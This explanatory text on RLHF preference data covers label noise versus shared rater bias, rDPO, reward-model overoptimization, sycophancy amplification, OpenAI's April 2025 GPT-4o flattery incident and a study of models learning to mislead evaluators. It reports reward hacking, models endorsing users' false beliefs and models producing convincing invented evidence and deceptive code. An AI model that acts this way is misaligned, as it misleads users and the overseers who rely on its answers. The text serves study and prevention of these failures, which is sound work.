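Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and random errors then flip one label in five. A keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of B's, which gives it 68% of the labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Random flips can't reverse the order at any rate below 50%.

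Now suppose raters make no random mistakes, but 20% of them always choose the longer answer. Of the other raters, 60% prefer the shorter one. The shorter answer receives 0.8 × 0.6, or 48% of the labels, so the longer answer gets the higher score even though most of the raters who read for quality preferred the shorter one. For the same pair, the table shows the chance that most labels favour the shorter answer under this bias and under random flips.

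| Labels collected | Accidents flip 20% of labels | 20% of raters always choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 89% | 34% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,001 | Practically 100% | Under 0.01% |

More data averages out random errors but makes a biased result more certain. A real reward model rarely sees many labels for the same pair of responses, but the same thing happens across pairs. Accidental label flips share no pattern for the model to learn, whereas labels that favor longer responses all train it to prefer length.

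Bias reverses close calls first. If some raters on a panel choose the longer answer because of its length, and 80% of the others prefer the shorter one, the biased raters would have to make up more than 37.5% of the panel to overturn the result. If only 55% of the others prefer the shorter answer, just over 9% would be enough.

Random errors still distort the reward model, mostly in the clearest cases. If 99% of raters would reject an answer, the true reward gap is 4.60, but flipping 20% of the labels shrinks it to 1.35. The reward model would then underestimate how bad the worst answers are.

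Agreement checks miss biases that raters share, which can come from working conditions as well as taste. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who rate under the same conditions may develop the same bias. Someone who deliberately corrupts feedback can also skew all the bad labels in the same direction, doing more harm than the same number of accidental errors.

### Correcting for a known error rate

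If errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, the arithmetic can run backwards. With an error rate of ε:

true share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

An observed share of 68% and an error rate of 0.2 give 0.48/0.6, which is the original 80%.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build this correction into training. For each pair, ordinary DPO calculates a loss, L, which is large when the model gives the recorded choice a low probability. Let L′ be the loss the same pair would have if its label were reversed. Their method, called rDPO, replaces L with:

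[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

When ε is 0.2, the loss is 1.33L − 0.33L′. Its average over the 80% of labels that are right and the 20% that are wrong equals the loss on clean labels. Each label also has a larger effect on the model than in ordinary DPO, so each wrong label does more damage, but right labels outnumber wrong ones.

An older method, conservative DPO, uses (1 − ε)L + εL′ instead. This makes the model less confident in every label, but it doesn't undo the noise. For the pair with an observed share of 68%, conservative DPO trains the model toward a preference of about 61%, and rDPO toward 80%.

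Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the resulting reviews, giving positive ones scores close to 1. They also applied the corrections to a separate reward model and trained against it with PPO.

| Training | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
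| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, no correction | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, rDPO's correction | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The test favoured the correction, because the researchers had flipped the labels themselves at one uniform rate and had already dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. On Anthropic's preference data, where the true rate is unknown, they tried four rates, and 0.1 worked best. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model then improved on its starting win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for the conservative version.

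The correction also can't recover the information lost to noise. In the paper's theoretical analysis, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as much when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

### When the errors depend on the answers

rDPO's correction moves every share away from 50%. That is right for random flips, but it makes a biased result worse. In the length example, the shorter answer has 48% of the labels. "Correcting" for an error rate of 0.2 lowers this to 46.7%, further from the true 60%. A developer who knew that a fifth of the panel always voted for length could recover the 60% by dividing 48% by 80%, but would need to know what the bias was and not just how many labels were wrong.

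Like Dawid–Skene, the formula treats real differences between people as errors. If a developer counts a careful 20% minority as noise, the correction raises the majority's share of the training target to 100%.

Newer methods often keep the same assumption. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) lists social biases among the causes of noise but represents all of them with a single noise rate below one half. Other methods don't require knowing the rate. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), ROPO reduces the influence of uncertain pairs, and R3M treats wrong labels as rare outliers. If a fifth of the raters prefer longer answers, neither description fits the resulting wrong labels. They aren't rare, and a model that has learned the pattern will be confident about them.

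### How much random noise training tolerates

Moderate random noise usually weakens training without ruining it. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) flipped 20% of the labels at random and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rate fell by 8.7% for ordinary DPO and by 2.9% to 5.4% for three modified methods, with the smallest fall for the paper's own method. The 20% noise rate is slightly higher than the 16% error rate estimated earlier for raters who agree on 73% of pairs.

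Methods that protect against noise can perform worse when there is little noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained models at noise settings of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. All the methods got worse as noise increased. The paper's robust method generally did worse than its rivals at low noise and better at high noise when an AI judge compared the results. It won at every noise level when reward models did the scoring, so the conclusion depends partly on the judge.

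Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, went further and changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The results still improved with more data much as they did with clean labels, though they fitted the predicted curve a little less closely. These errors were milder than uniform flips. The researchers drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, so most errors fell on pairs of similar quality, where choosing the wrong answer does little harm.

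All these experiments used artificial noise, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a bias that real raters share. A developer can't conclude from them that a dataset with 20% bad labels is safe.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization, in which reward keeps rising while quality falls, can happen even when every label is correct. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. Its scores defined true quality, so its labels contained no errors.

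The researchers trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised a language model against each of them. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on climbing. When the language model wrote n answers and the reward model picked the best, the gain in gold score followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL drift from the starting model, α describes the early gains, and β describes how fast they wear off. The gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d reached 2.5 and reach zero when d reached 5. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

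More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. Penalizing drift, the usual safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score for the same amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

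Independent random error in the scores doesn't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points higher will then be 1 point better on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors they observed must have been of another kind. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking is unchanged. The harm comes from errors that favour behaviour that training is likely to find.

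Recent work has tied the safe amount of optimization to the amount of feedback. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a limit on the achievable improvement that grows roughly with:

√min(log M, K)

A developer who allows too little KL drift wastes feedback, and one who allows much more than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, risks overoptimization. Further progress takes many more comparisons because the limit on progress grows with the square root of log M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises that limit by only about 41%.

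The measurements show that returns diminish, but not the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well as one based on its square root (R² of 0.990 and 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). Full training on human feedback might behave differently, because the experiment selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written, and the labels came from an AI.

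Collecting new feedback on the trained model's answers helps, because raters can penalise any tricks it has learned. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research finding that each round of retraining the reward model brings a smaller benefit.

Overoptimization also happens in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Length was an easy shortcut, and smaller models relied on it more. Adding a length correction to the training didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse, presumably because the models could still exploit something else.

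### From agreeable answers to a sycophantic model

Agreement is a more serious shortcut than length because an answer can please a user by confirming their mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data to see which features of an answer predicted raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Raters also tended to favour truthful answers, but truthfulness and agreement conflict when the user is wrong.

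The pressure toward agreeable answers varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. Many of the largest differences occurred where agreeing was appropriate, such as when the user was right. A preference for an agreeable answer is therefore not always a preference for flattery.

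Even a small bias can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this happens. Under weak optimization, a model becomes more sycophantic if answers that endorse a false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Stronger optimization magnifies the difference.

For example, suppose a model initially endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every such endorsement 0.5 points above a correction. That gap corresponds to raters preferring the endorsement 62% of the time. By the formula given earlier, RLHF multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(0.5/τ):

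| Penalty on drift (τ) | How often the trained model endorses the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

The rate also depends on the starting model. If that model endorsed the belief only once in a thousand answers, the rate with τ at 0.2 would be 1.2%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the starting model's answers were already mixed.

Average rewards can also be misleading. Strong optimization favours the highest-scoring answers, so a few answers that agree with the user and receive extreme rewards can increase sycophancy, even when answers that correct the user score better on average. A short training run might look safe because the increase appears only with longer training.

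In experiments across several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the direction of this reward gap predicted which way behaviour would drift. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeable answers to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. The developer would need a reliable way to tell when a user is wrong, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

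### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is the best-documented case of this problem in a widely used product. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

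OpenAI says the thumbs ratings it had added to the training are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that they can favour agreeable replies. The update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

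OpenAI's tests before launch had serious gaps. Its offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The small trial with real users measured success partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well in the trial.

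Expert testers had offered a more independent check, but OpenAI overruled their doubts. The testers hadn't explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

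OpenAI then promised to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its approval process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. These changes address the failure well because they let people overrule a favourable score, but the post was published too early to include evidence of how well they worked.

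### Can RLHF teach a model to persuade its evaluators?

Raters who don't have time to check an answer have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to exploit this during training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

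The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments, giving them three minutes and access to the passage. They also hired 10 students to judge the programs, giving them ten minutes and the ability to run the code. The passage task used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, the reward came from the two easiest software tests, as a stand-in for the simple tests people tended to write.

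RLHF barely improved correctness, but people approved the answers more often. The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
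| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The evaluators put no less effort into checking the model's work after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer obvious contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote.

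*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later review of the code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, greatly weakens the passage results. It found that the reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't check whether an argument was true. The language model received only a short opening section. In about 86% to 88% of cases, by GPT-4o's assessment, that section lacked the information needed to answer the question. Even before RLHF, the model chose answer B 88.5% of the time. It couldn't learn to answer correctly, so RLHF could improve little except its persuasiveness.

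The reviewers repeated the passage experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

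Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or test the other two setups. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault: around a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the review that includes the original team's reply, the reviewers say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened descriptions explained most of the programming result. The original team replies that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that hiding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it.

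That defence is reasonable for some work, but it narrows the finding. The passage experiment is evidence that training can make a model more persuasive when neither the model nor its reward has access to the facts, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF does so when both have that access. The practical lesson for developers is to give raters and reward models the material they need to check an answer, especially a long or technical one.

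### Checks after training

A rising reward is not enough reason to approve a model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the finished system with new human judgments, prompts designed to make it fail, safety tests and checks of its confidence. The failures above suggest more specific tests.

To test for sycophancy, a developer can ask the model each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong belief, and compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. With 400 questions, a rise from 20% to 29% in how often the model endorses the wrong belief would be clearly larger than chance variation. The test should also include users who are right, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would pass.

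To check for length bias, the developer can measure a new model's win rate in comparisons where both answers are about the same length. If the model wins 60% of all comparisons but only 50% of these, most of the apparent improvement probably comes from writing longer answers.

Experts with the full source material and no time limit can look for persuasive mistakes by rechecking a sample of answers that ordinary raters approved. The share they reject should not rise during training. Quick inspection by the developer's own staff is a weaker safeguard because developers can be misled too, as Wen and colleagues point out. Automated detection may not help either. One method that uses a model's internal activity had almost perfectly detected flaws that other researchers planted on purpose, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing.

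Some problems will appear only after release, when people use the model for longer and for purposes nobody tested. A developer can limit the damage by releasing an update to a small group first, watching for complaints as well as approval, and keeping the previous version ready to restore. Although OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o to return to, users still had the flattering version for several days.
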